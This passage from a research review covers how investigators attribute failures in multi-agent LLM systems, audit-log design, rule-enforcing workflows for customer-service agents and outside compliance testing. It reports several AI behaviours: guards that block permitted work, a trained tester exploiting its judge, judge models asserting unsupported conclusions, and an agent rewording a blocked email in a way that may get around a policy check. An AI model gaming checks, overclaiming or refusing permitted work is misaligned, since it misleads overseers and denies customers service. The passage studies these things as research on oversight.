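Re-running the system helped a little. The judge first named up to three suspect steps. A program then replayed the run, changed the input at each suspect step to steer the agent away from the mistake, and tracked the next three steps. This raised step-level accuracy to 33.3% and left component-level accuracy almost unchanged, at 66.7%. Chen and colleagues did not continue these runs to the end because they had found that correcting a step often doesn't guarantee success, which is a problem for any definition that assumes one correction would have made the run succeed.

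Early errors were especially hard to find in Magentic-One's traces. Step-level accuracy was 8% when the decisive error fell in the first third of the run and 52% when it fell in the last third. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the original mistake may look plausible until its consequences appear several steps later. For example, counting days from dispatch seems sensible to a reader who hasn't just read the rules.

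### Which parts of a record matter

A trace can show that something failed without showing where. *TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) demonstrated this with 216 artificial failures and 96 clean runs. In each failure, one component chose a reference to the wrong customer order, document or support ticket. The reference was valid, so nothing looked wrong until a later component used it to update the wrong record and a final check failed.

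Five language models then tried to find the step where the wrong choice was made. With the full trace, their accuracy ranged from 33.8% to 97.2%. Zhu and Pu also produced reduced traces, including two that kept only generic fields from OpenTelemetry and OpenInference, which are standards for recording what software does. With these two traces, the models still detected nearly every failure, but none found the origin of more than 0.5% of them. They almost always pointed to the visible symptom, the update to the wrong record. Zhu and Pu chose these fields conservatively, so a developer could record more within either standard.

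The most important field was the content of the decision, meaning which reference the component had chosen. Without it, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Part of that drop came from the test's design, because removing the field made failures with two different origins look identical, so no model could have scored above 50%. Removing the information that linked each reference to its record lowered accuracy by 19 to 80 percentage points. In the tablet example, an investigator likewise needs a record of which date the planner chose and which rule it was applying, not only of the refused refund.

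Zhu and Pu also told the models to say so when a trace couldn't show where a failure originated. On the more detailed of the unsolvable traces, Claude Opus 5 still named an origin in 12.5% of cases, GPT-5.5 in 87.5%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max in 100%. An instruction to rule out other explanations first reduced the rate to zero for Claude Opus 5 and 38.9% for GPT-5.5, but didn't change it for the other two. An overseer who reads only the model's verdict could mistake a guess for a conclusion supported by the trace.

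### Teams of agents and a single agent

If failures were traceable because an agent is divided into parts, attribution should work better on teams than on a single agent. TraceElephant includes two teams, Captain-Agent and Magentic-One, and a single-agent system, SWE-Agent, which repairs software. For SWE-Agent, the experts assigned blame to functions such as planning and tool use instead of to separate agents.

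| System | Failures | Accuracy by component | Accuracy by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain-Agent (team assembled for each task) | 85 | 67.1% | 30.6% |
| Magentic-One (fixed team) | 91 | 67.0% | 30.8% |
| SWE-Agent (single agent) | 44 | 63.6% | 29.6% |

Attribution was about equally accurate on all three, but removing inputs and metadata from the records nearly halved step-level accuracy. This suggests that complete records mattered more than the division into agents.

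The evidence is only suggestive, because the systems differ in much more than their structure. The teams answered research questions, while SWE-Agent repaired code, where a failed test may give the judge a clue. The systems also have different numbers of components, so a lucky guess is more likely for some than for others. The SWE-Agent sample has just 44 failures, so the 95% margin of error on its accuracy by step is about 13 percentage points, which is large enough to hide a real difference.

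SWE-Agent also has distinct parts, since its functions have names and the metadata describe them. Removing metadata reduced accuracy, so knowing how a system is organised seems to help. For a fair test, researchers would have to run the same model on the same tasks, once as a team and once as a single agent, and keep equally complete records of both.

### Results from late 2026

Newer methods have improved considerably on the original Who&When results. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) reconstruct how information passed from step to step to separate the origin of an error from the steps that carried it forward and from the final symptom. Their system runs on GPT-4o, as the original tests did, so the gain doesn't come from a newer model.

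In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also map which steps used which earlier results. In one run, an agent had to count the films that appeared in two top-ten rankings. At step 12, a web-browsing agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place. At step 16, another agent left that film out and used the eleventh one instead, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. Since the table was correct, the method traced the failure to step 16, as the experts had.

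In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) simply prompted five commercial models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. In the table, "short" logs come from automatically assembled teams and average nine steps, and "long" logs come from Magentic-One.

| Method | Failures | Accuracy by component | Accuracy by step |
|---|---|---|---|
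| Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Zheng and colleagues, five newer models | Who&When, short | 57–67% | 43–52% |
| Zheng and colleagues, five newer models | Who&When, long | 57–82% | 25–39% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Who&When, short | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Liao and colleagues, GPT-4o | Who&When, long | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Deng and colleagues, GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
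| Deng and colleagues, GLM-5.2 | Who&When Pro | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The best methods now find the exact step where the error occurred in about half of the original benchmark's failures, and in fewer of the long ones. Who&When Pro looks much easier, but its designers inserted the errors, and its scoring sometimes accepts more than one answer. Similarly, the models that located up to 97.2% of Zhu and Pu's artificial faults located between 9.6% and 24.3% of TraceElephant's natural ones, although Zhu and Pu had shortened each input to 3,000 characters. Tests with inserted faults, such as Mohammadi's support desk, may therefore overstate how well a judge finds faults that arise in ordinary use.

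A developer may not need to know the exact step where an error occurred. In Deng and colleagues' tests, a model that read the whole log came within three steps of the error in 61% to 73% of failures, about as often as their own method did. But three steps either way covers most of a nine-step log, so this standard is easy to meet on most of the benchmark.

Zheng and colleagues found that a judge model can also extract more from the log than its answer shows. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activations of small open models. On the short logs, a probe on one Qwen model located the decisive step in 47.6% of failures, while the same model with the best prompt located it in 14.3%. Unlike the prompted model, the probes were trained on labelled failures from the benchmark, which may explain some of the gap.

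### Failures between agents

Dividing an agent into parts also makes new failures possible. In a self-driving car, an interface can lose information because its format has no field for it. LLM agents can put anything into a message, but nothing makes them include what the next agent needs.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues failures in 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent systems and sorts them into 14 kinds in three groups.

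| Group | Share of failures | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Ignoring the task's requirements, repeating steps, losing the conversation history |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Not asking for clarification, ignoring another agent's message |
| Verification | 23.5% | Checking incompletely, incorrectly or not at all |

In one of their examples, an agent in charge of a phone had information about the kind of username a login required but didn't pass it to its supervising agent. The supervisor didn't request it, and the login failed. Each agent's messages might look reasonable when read separately. The fault is an omission, so a search for the first wrong statement could easily miss it.

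Cemri and colleagues raised success rates by 9.4% and 15.6% with two redesigns, so developers can prevent some of these failures by organising the agents better. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches the three groups of failures to three places to check: the instructions each agent receives, the handoffs between agents, and the test that decides whether the job is finished. In the tablet example, a check on the handoff at step 1 would have tested whether the plan counted from the right date.

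Small risks compound across handoffs, as they do across driving modules. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) reanalyses the same traces on the assumption that each handoff goes wrong independently with probability q. The chance of at least one misalignment in h handoffs is then

P = 1 − (1 − q)ʰ.

For ChatDev, a team of agents that writes software, 62.1% of runs contained a misalignment. A typical run has about 20 handoffs, so an error rate of q ≈ 4.7% per handoff would be enough to affect that many runs if errors were independent. Failures cluster here too, so the figure is only a rough guide.

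The reanalysis had to leave out all 597 traces from a system called AG2, over a third of the collection, because 95% of them didn't show when one of the system's agents stopped and another started.

Which failures can occur also depends on how the agents share information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examines agents that each keep their own private records, as agents from different companies might. Some of Cemri and colleagues' categories, such as a lost shared history, no longer apply in this setting, and new ones appear, such as an agent never discovering that another agent could have done the job. An investigator with access to only one agent's records would have trouble detecting that kind of failure.

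### Designing records in from the start

Nian and colleagues argue that developers should treat the ability to audit an agent as a design requirement, because investigators can't recover information that nobody recorded. They list five questions that an auditor must be able to answer. Answering them for the refused tablet would require the following records.

| Question | What the record needs |
|---|---|
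| What happened? | Each action with its inputs and results |
| In what context? | Retries, blocked attempts and approvals as well as the final action |
| Did the agent follow the rules? | Every fact the rules mention, including the delivery date |
| Who was responsible? | The chain of delegation from the request to the reply |
| Is the evidence trustworthy? | Protection against later changes |

Whether an action is judged acceptable can depend on its context. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. From a log of only the sent email, a reviewer couldn't tell whether the agent had fixed the problem or found wording that got around the check.

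A log with no field for approvals can't show whether an agent obeyed a rule that requires them. Nian and colleagues prove that the same holds for any field that a machine-checkable rule depends on, however many other events the log contains. Developers can find such gaps before launch by checking that the log has a field for every fact mentioned in the written rules.

A developer can protect the log by adding to each entry a code calculated from the entry before it, so that a changed entry no longer matches the code in the next one. A digital signature then lets outsiders verify the log without relying on the company's own system. Neither measure proves that the original entries were true or complete.

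Nian and colleagues cite Aegis, the program that inspects tool calls within milliseconds, as evidence that this is practical. In a prepared test, it blocked all 48 attacks, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. It also produces signed records of its decisions. However, it is more reliable at recording which agent made a call than at recording the chain of agents that led to it. An investigator needs that chain when a planner's mistake surfaces in another agent's action.

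Complete records may expose customers' personal details and a company's private instructions, so Chen and colleagues removed personal identifiers from their traces before release. A record of everything a model received also doesn't show what it relied on, as the experiments with edited reasoning showed for driving models. To find out, an investigator may have to re-run the agent with one input changed, which is possible only if the developer has kept the same model, instructions and tools.

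Investigators can sometimes recover part of a missing record. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which passage. With all the names removed, the method identified the right agent in 21.5% to 24.5% of cases, compared with at most 4.2% for other methods. But it also requires advance preparation, because the developer has to build the signal into the agents before they write anything.

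## Trials of LLM agents bound to written workflows and rules

A complete trace helps an investigator only after an agent has broken a rule. To prevent violations, developers can turn the written rules into a structure that the agent must follow. In trials with simulated customers, this has greatly improved compliance for some kinds of work. But a language model often still makes the decisions that the readable rules depend on.

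### From a written rule to a blocked refund

*POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) describes a system of the same name that steers a customer-service agent through a company's procedures. Before the agent is deployed, a language model translates the written rules into a workflow graph. Each node is one step, such as a question to the customer, a lookup or permission to use a tool, and has a condition that must hold before the request can move on. After each customer message, a separate language model, the verifier, reads the conversation, finds the first unmet condition and sends the agent an instruction.

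Suppose a customer wants to return a kettle and have the money refunded to the debit card they used to buy it. Under the benchmark's retail rules, the agent must identify the customer, check that the order has the status "delivered", list the details of the return and get an explicit "yes". The rules allow a refund to the debit card because it was the original payment method.

| Step | What happens | What makes the decision |
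|---|---|---|
| Translate the rules | Each rule becomes a node in the graph's branch for returns | A language model; people review the graph |
| Find the current state | The customer asks for a refund, but nobody has confirmed their identity, so the request waits at that node | The verifier |
| Establish the facts | The agent looks up the customer and the order | The database supplies the status; the verifier judges whether it meets the condition |
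| Check the proposed action | The agent tries to issue the return before the customer has agreed to it | Code removes the call because the return tool isn't open |
| Send a correction | The agent must list the item and refund method and ask for a "yes" | The verifier |
| Judge the reply | The customer writes, "Sure, whatever's quickest" | The verifier decides whether this is consent |
| Allow the action | The return tool opens and the call runs | Code applies the verifier's decision |

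Anyone can read the rule that a return needs an explicit "yes", but the code checks only whether the verifier has opened the return tool. A supervisor who reads "authorised" in the log therefore sees only the verifier's judgement, just as one who reads "eligible" in a field filled in by a language model sees only that model's judgement. PolicyGuide reduces the risk of error by instructing the verifier to accept facts only from tool results, not from the customer's word. No tool can look up consent, though, so the verifier has to judge it from what the customer wrote.

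The code is also less strict than the table suggests. After blocking one unauthorised call, it lets further ones through until the customer's next message, so that the agent can correct itself and try again. When the researchers forced an agent to repeat the blocked call immediately, all 13 repeats ran. Kang and colleagues describe the system as advisory, since it blocks the first attempt but then relies on the agent to follow the correction.

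### Results in three customer-service domains

The trials used tau2-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company. The agent must refuse a forbidden request in some tasks and complete a permitted one in others. A run succeeds if the company's database ends up in the right state and the agent has given the customer the required information.

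Each agent attempted each task four times. If c of n attempts succeed, then

Pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With four attempts, Pass^4 is 1 if all four succeed and 0 otherwise. The difference from ordinary accuracy can be large. The unguarded agent succeeded in 38.4% of its telecom attempts, but in all four attempts on only 19.3% of tasks. If every attempt had had the same independent chance, that figure would have been about 2%, so the agent handled some tasks reliably and others hardly ever.

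Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuide with an unguarded agent and two guards, ToolGuard and PolicyGuard, that check a call only if it would change the company's data. ToolGuard checks calls with code written in advance, which was available only for the airline. PolicyGuard uses a language model that reads the whole conversation. The agent and both model-based checks ran on GPT 5.4.

| System | Airline Pass^4 | Retail Pass^4 | Telecom Pass^4 |
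|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 46.0% | 59.6% | 19.3% |
| ToolGuard | 52.0% | – | – |
| PolicyGuard | 58.0% | 60.5% | 20.2% |
| PolicyGuide | 62.0% | 61.4% | 61.4% |

PolicyGuide averaged 62% across the domains, compared with 42% for the unguarded agent. Nearly all the evidence for guiding the whole workflow comes from the telecom domain. In retail, PolicyGuide wasn't significantly better than the unguarded agent or PolicyGuard. In the airline domain, it beat the unguarded agent but wasn't significantly better than PolicyGuard.

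The written rules explain this pattern. Of the 50 telecom requirements, 27 fix an order of steps, compared with 2 of 43 for the airline and 1 of 28 for retail. For example, the telecom agent must send a payment request, wait for the customer to accept it, take the payment and then confirm that the bill is marked as paid. Many repairs happen on the customer's phone, so the agent may skip a required test without making a tool call that a guard would inspect. Most retail rules are conditions that the agent can meet in any order before a single action, which suits a guard on that action.

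Two variants show which parts of PolicyGuide mattered. One gave the agent the graph to read and removed the verifier. The other kept the verifier but gave it the rules as ordinary text. The retail and telecom figures for these variants come from smaller sets of 40 tasks.

| Version | Airline Pass^4 | Retail Pass^4 | Telecom Pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 46.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Agent reads the graph, no verifier | 48.0% | 35.0% | 32.5% |
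| Verifier with rules as plain text | 52.0% | 57.5% | 35.0% |
| Verifier with the graph | 62.0% | 72.5% | 67.5% |

In retail, an agent that had the graph in its prompt did much worse than one without it. A workflow that the agent only reads is a descriptive structure, and this one may also have distracted the agent. The verifier with plain text ran as often as PolicyGuide and used the same model, so extra computation alone can't explain why PolicyGuide did better.

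A correct outcome doesn't prove that the agent followed the procedure. Two of the researchers separately worked out the required order of events for the telecom tasks, then agreed on a common list. Of 160 runs with PolicyGuide, 142 ended correctly, but only 90 of those followed every required step. Without PolicyGuide, 79 runs ended correctly, and 28 of those followed every required step. An overseer who checked only outcomes would therefore miss a breach of procedure in more than a third of PolicyGuide's successful runs.

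PolicyGuide also did better against customers who lied about their eligibility. In 20 airline tasks, they obtained a forbidden action in 8.7% of attempts with PolicyGuide, 12.5% with PolicyGuard and 20% with no guard.

To achieve this compliance, the verifier ran 7 to 12 times per conversation, which added $0.34 to $0.56 to the cost of each one. The average retail conversation took 194 seconds instead of 35, and conversations in the other domains slowed down by a similar factor. The added time and cost may be acceptable for a $900 refund, but less so for a question about opening hours.

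### When a fixed rule overrides a model

PolicyGuide leaves most judgements to a model. *Policy-as-Skill* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) instead tested a design in which a fixed rule can replace the model's answer. A small Gemma model received a case and the relevant written rules, then decided whether the action was prohibited, was allowed on conditions or needed human review. In one version, code checked only the model's citations and records. In another, a deterministic controller could also overrule the decision based on the wording of the retrieved rules.

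| Type of task (150 each) | Model decides | Controller can overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting conflicts between rules | 40.7% | 100% |
| Checking compliance | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Answering questions about rules | 40.7% | 32.0% |
| Classifying risk | 70.7% | 47.3% |
| All 600 | 53.8% | 61.2% |

The overall gain comes from the conflict tasks, where the correct answer was always "needs review". A single line of code that always gave this answer would also have scored 100% on them. On the other 450 tasks, the controller lowered accuracy from 58.2% to 48.2%. In total, it changed 401 decisions: 181 from wrong to right, 137 from right to wrong, and 83 from one wrong answer to another.

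Even these figures may overstate the controller's performance, because its developers had studied errors on the same tasks while building it. The rules were also invented for the test, and a single expert decided the correct answers. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues recommend deterministic control only where a rule is precise, such as an outright prohibition or a missing document. That would include the refund check on payment methods but not a judgement about risk.

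*Separating Diagnosis from Control* (Zhong, Su and Witbrock, 2026) reports a more favourable result from a simulation of loneliness among 30 care home residents over 200 days. Every week, a language model assessed lonely residents and rated their need for home visits. Explicit formulas then adjusted the programme. If the average rating for visits exceeded 0.75, the chance that an eligible resident received a visit rose by 0.05, to a maximum of 0.5, and the loneliness threshold for eligibility fell by 0.02, to a minimum of 0.4. In the rival design, a language model chose these settings directly within the same limits.

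Final loneliness, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.607 with the formulas and 0.687 when the model had direct control, a difference the paper gives as 11.7%. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the formulas being steadier than the model, whose settings fluctuated.

A simpler explanation is that the formulas provided more visits. In all four runs they moved steadily to the most generous settings allowed, and the measure of success didn't count the cost of visits. A fixed programme with those settings from the first day might have done as well, but the researchers tested only a much less generous one. The formulas also used the model's ratings, so a readable rule again depended on a hidden judgement. Raising the cut-off from 0.75 to 0.85 increased final loneliness from 0.636 to 0.680 in the two runs that tested it.

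In one small simulation, readable control rules performed no worse than the one 8-billion-parameter model tested. This doesn't show that the rules would beat a stronger model, or that either design would help real residents.

### How enforced rules fail

A translation of written rules into a graph can pass automatic checks and still be wrong. PolicyGuide's instructions for writing graphs warn against a condition such as "the agent has checked whether the order is eligible", which becomes true once the agent checks, even if the order is ineligible. The condition has to be that the order is eligible. PolicyGuide's automatic checks can confirm that every node is reachable and every tool exists, but they would accept either condition. The researchers therefore compared all three graphs, 389 nodes in total, with the source rules by hand. The trial with insurance contracts showed that such a comparison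 can catch many translation errors.

Rules also fail to cover some cases. PolicyGuide's graphs send any unsupported request to a refusal or to a human. That limits the damage but doesn't help a customer whose reasonable request nobody anticipated.

A verifier can also miss violations because of when it runs. Kang and colleagues prove that even a verifier that never makes a mistake, and whose refusals the agent can't override, guarantees compliance only if it runs at every point where the conversation could first break the rules, before the agent's next action takes effect. A guard that checks only data changes, for example, misses a forbidden promise made in conversation. PolicyGuide runs after customer messages, so it can miss a mistake that the agent makes between two of them.

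Rules that exist only in the prompt may disappear before the agent decides. A model can read only a limited amount of text, so the surrounding software has to shorten or summarise long histories. In *Ghost in the Context*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) describes a software agent that must not delete release files until a verification succeeds. As logs and comments accumulate, the surrounding software may cut the instruction or replace it with a weaker summary, and the model never receives the original.

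Santos-Grueiro replayed recorded agent runs with less and less room in the prompt. Instructions in a protected part of the prompt survived, while those stored as ordinary history could disappear or become weaker, depending on the software. But in a separate test of 90 runs, no agent proposed an unsafe action, so a lost rule doesn't always lead to a violation. Developers can have the software confirm before each decision that all applicable rules fit in the prompt, and stop if they don't. A coded check on the action itself has the advantage of not depending on what the model could read.

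Strict enforcement can also stop legitimate work. ToolGuard raised the airline agent's rate of correctly handling forbidden requests from 86.5% to 96.9%, but cut its success rate on permitted requests from 43.3% to 21.2%. About half of the benchmark's airline tasks involve forbidden requests, whereas a real airline would probably receive far fewer. If 50 of 1,000 requests were forbidden, then at the measured rates an agent with ToolGuard would correctly handle about 5 more forbidden requests and about 210 fewer permitted ones than the unguarded agent. An agent with PolicyGuide would correctly handle about 6 more forbidden requests and 146 more permitted ones, so a guard can improve compliance without reducing success on permitted requests.

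In 10 of PolicyGuide's 18 failed telecom runs, the verifier sent the customer to a human although the rules allowed a repair. In the other 8, the agent should have transferred the customer but never did. Developers who count only forbidden actions can easily overlook the unnecessary transfers, because a transfer looks safe.

### Fixed workflows and free-running agents

A workflow can prescribe how an agent solves a problem as well as what it may do. Software repair offers the clearest comparisons because tests can show whether a repair works. Agentless, an early system, has a model find the fault, write a repair and validate it in fixed stages. A free-running agent decides which files to open, which commands to run and when to stop. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites Agentless as evidence that a fixed pipeline can repair software better than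 an agent that plans dynamically.

That ranking has since reversed. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) gave three models the same 100 repair tasks in six harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model instructions and tools and manages its work.

| Tasks solved (of 100) | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pipeline (Agentless) | 39 | 23 | 17 |
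| Fixed phases, model directs the search | 19 | 28 | 27 |
| Worst of four free-running harnesses | 22 | 42 | 22 |
| Best of four free-running harnesses | 63 | 51 | 54 |

With every model, the best free-running harness solved at least 24 more tasks than the pipeline. But one free-running harness solved only 22 tasks with Qwen3-Coder-Next, and 95% of its failures were runs that stalled, repeated themselves or used up their budget.

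The comparison puts the pipeline at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues let it write only one repair and turned off its internal tests, one of its three stages. It also used 0.1 to 0.2 million tokens (units of text) per solved task, while the free-running harnesses used 4.3 to 87.8 million. A developer could run the pipeline many times with the tokens used for one free-running solution, then use tests to choose among the results. An overseer would also have less to read, since the pipeline typically called the model 4 times per task and the free-running harnesses called it 23 to 169 times.

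Small differences in such rankings mean little. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three free-running harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness altered the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did rerunning the same harness unchanged. Zhao and colleagues ran each combination only once, so a lead of two or three tasks may be chance, but the pipeline's deficit of 24 to 37 tasks is too large to be explained that way.

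Fixed structure also affects which problems a model can solve. In *ReCreate* (2026), five systems built on GPT-4o together repaired 184 of 300 faults, while the best alone repaired 147. Only 52 were repaired by all five. A developer who commits to one workflow therefore leaves unsolved some problems that the model could have solved with a different one.

### Whether the cost grows as models improve

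Prescribing an agent's method seems to hurt performance more, or at least help it less, as models improve. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé, 2026) studied agents that build machine-learning systems for up to 24 hours. It compared a single free-running session with four elaborate harnesses, using the same models, hardware and time limit. With the strong GLM 5.2 model, the free-running session won a medal in 62.5% of competitions, compared with 47.1% for the best harness. With the smaller Gemma 4 31B, a harness that prescribes how to search through candidate programs did slightly better than the free-running session, but the difference was within the margin of error.

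Brilliantov and colleagues attribute the change to how developers now train models. Early harnesses had to run code, record what had been tried and choose the next attempt, because the model could only return text. Models trained to use tools can do this themselves. Access to a computer improved results far more than any search procedure or team of agents added on top. The free-running session cost more in model fees, about $12 per run compared with $2 for one of the harnesses, because the model kept rereading the session's long history.

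Other, weaker evidence supports the same conclusion. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), another survey, collects repair rates for models in different harnesses. They ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. The Opus results include no fixed pipeline, so they show that the choice of harness matters less for the newer models but not whether fixed pipelines have caught up with other harnesses. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which prompting techniques became less useful or harmful with stronger models.

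There are exceptions. Of the models Zhao and colleagues tested, Qwen3-Coder-Next solved the most tasks overall and lost the least from the fixed pipeline. In open-ended work on choosing training data, *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) found that a detailed scaffold could get usable results from a model that otherwise produced only plans. The paper notes that such a scaffold tests an agent's ability to carry out a method, not to discover one.

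Even a more capable model has to be given the rules about what it may do, because it can't work out a company's refund terms by itself. In the airline trial, PolicyGuide raised Pass^4 from 46% to 62% for GPT 5.4 and from 48% to 68% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started highest, at 72%, and gained least, rising to 78%, a score it also reached with the simpler PolicyGuard. Nobody has yet tested one enforced set of rules on successive generations of the same model, which would show whether this pattern holds as models improve.

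Developers of capable agents therefore have good reason to enforce limits on actions while leaving the method to the model. This keeps the checks that protect customers but makes the agent's method somewhat less predictable.

### Testing compliance from outside

An overseer can also leave the agent as it is and test whether it breaks the rules. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to do this by posing as a customer. The tester has access only to the agent's replies, not its prompt, weights or tool calls, so it works the same way on a free-running agent, a fixed workflow or a competitor's product.

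The trial used a flight-booking agent with eight tools and 20 written rules, such as quoting prices only in dollars and asking for confirmation before booking. During training, the tester earned full credit the first time it exposed a violation of a rule in a conversation, half credit the second time and nothing after that, which discouraged it from repeating one easy trick. It also lost credit for messages that didn't sound like a customer's.

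| Tester, 50 conversations | Rules it caught the agent breaking (of 20) |
|---|---|
| Scripted conversations | 1 |
| Larger model, no training | 7 |
| Larger model, given examples | 9 |
| Trained PROBE tester | 11 |
| Larger model playing a cooperative customer | 12 |

PROBE, a tester that adapts to the agent's replies, found far more violations than a fixed script. The script matched PROBE only when an expert had supplied the triggers for each violation. But a larger model that just tried to complete bookings found one more violation than PROBE, so adversarial training may matter less than having conversations that reach a booking.

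These figures come from a second round of scoring. In the first, a language model judged four of the rules, and PROBE appeared to have found 12 violations. Two of the researchers then labelled 208 of the judge's cases, and its labels matched theirs on only 39.6%. None of the breaches of the confirmation rule that it reported in that sample was real. One version of the tester had learned to exploit the judge, which raised the number of these false alarms from 133 to 302 during training. Testing an agent from outside can therefore depend on a hidden judgement as much as enforcing a workflow can.

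Scoring also requires more access than testing does. In one conversation, the tester requested a flight without naming a departure airport. The agent correctly asked for one, but it had already called the search tool without this required information. The violation was visible only in the trace, so a regulator or customer who could see only the conversation would have missed it. Outsiders get the full benefit of an explicit policy only if the company shares its traces and written rules.

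PROBE rarely reached the most consequential actions. In one set of 50 conversations, the agent searched for flights 461 times but made only 3 bookings, so it had no chance to break most of the rules about booking. The tester's skill transferred only partly to other agents. In an agent built on a different model, the tester found 8 violated rules. In another trial on tau-bench, the predecessor of tau2-bench, training a tester raised the number of violated rules it found from 2 to 3 out of 10.

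A violation found by a tester is evidence of what the agent does, whatever its written rules say. Finding no violations is much weaker evidence that the agent follows its rules, especially for rare actions such as cancelling a booking. Coded checks work best for these actions because they run whenever the agent attempts one. It is hard to code a check for whether the agent should have mentioned a better fare, but a tester can discover this in an ordinary conversation. Developers can turn each violation into a test and repeat it whenever they change the model or the workflow.
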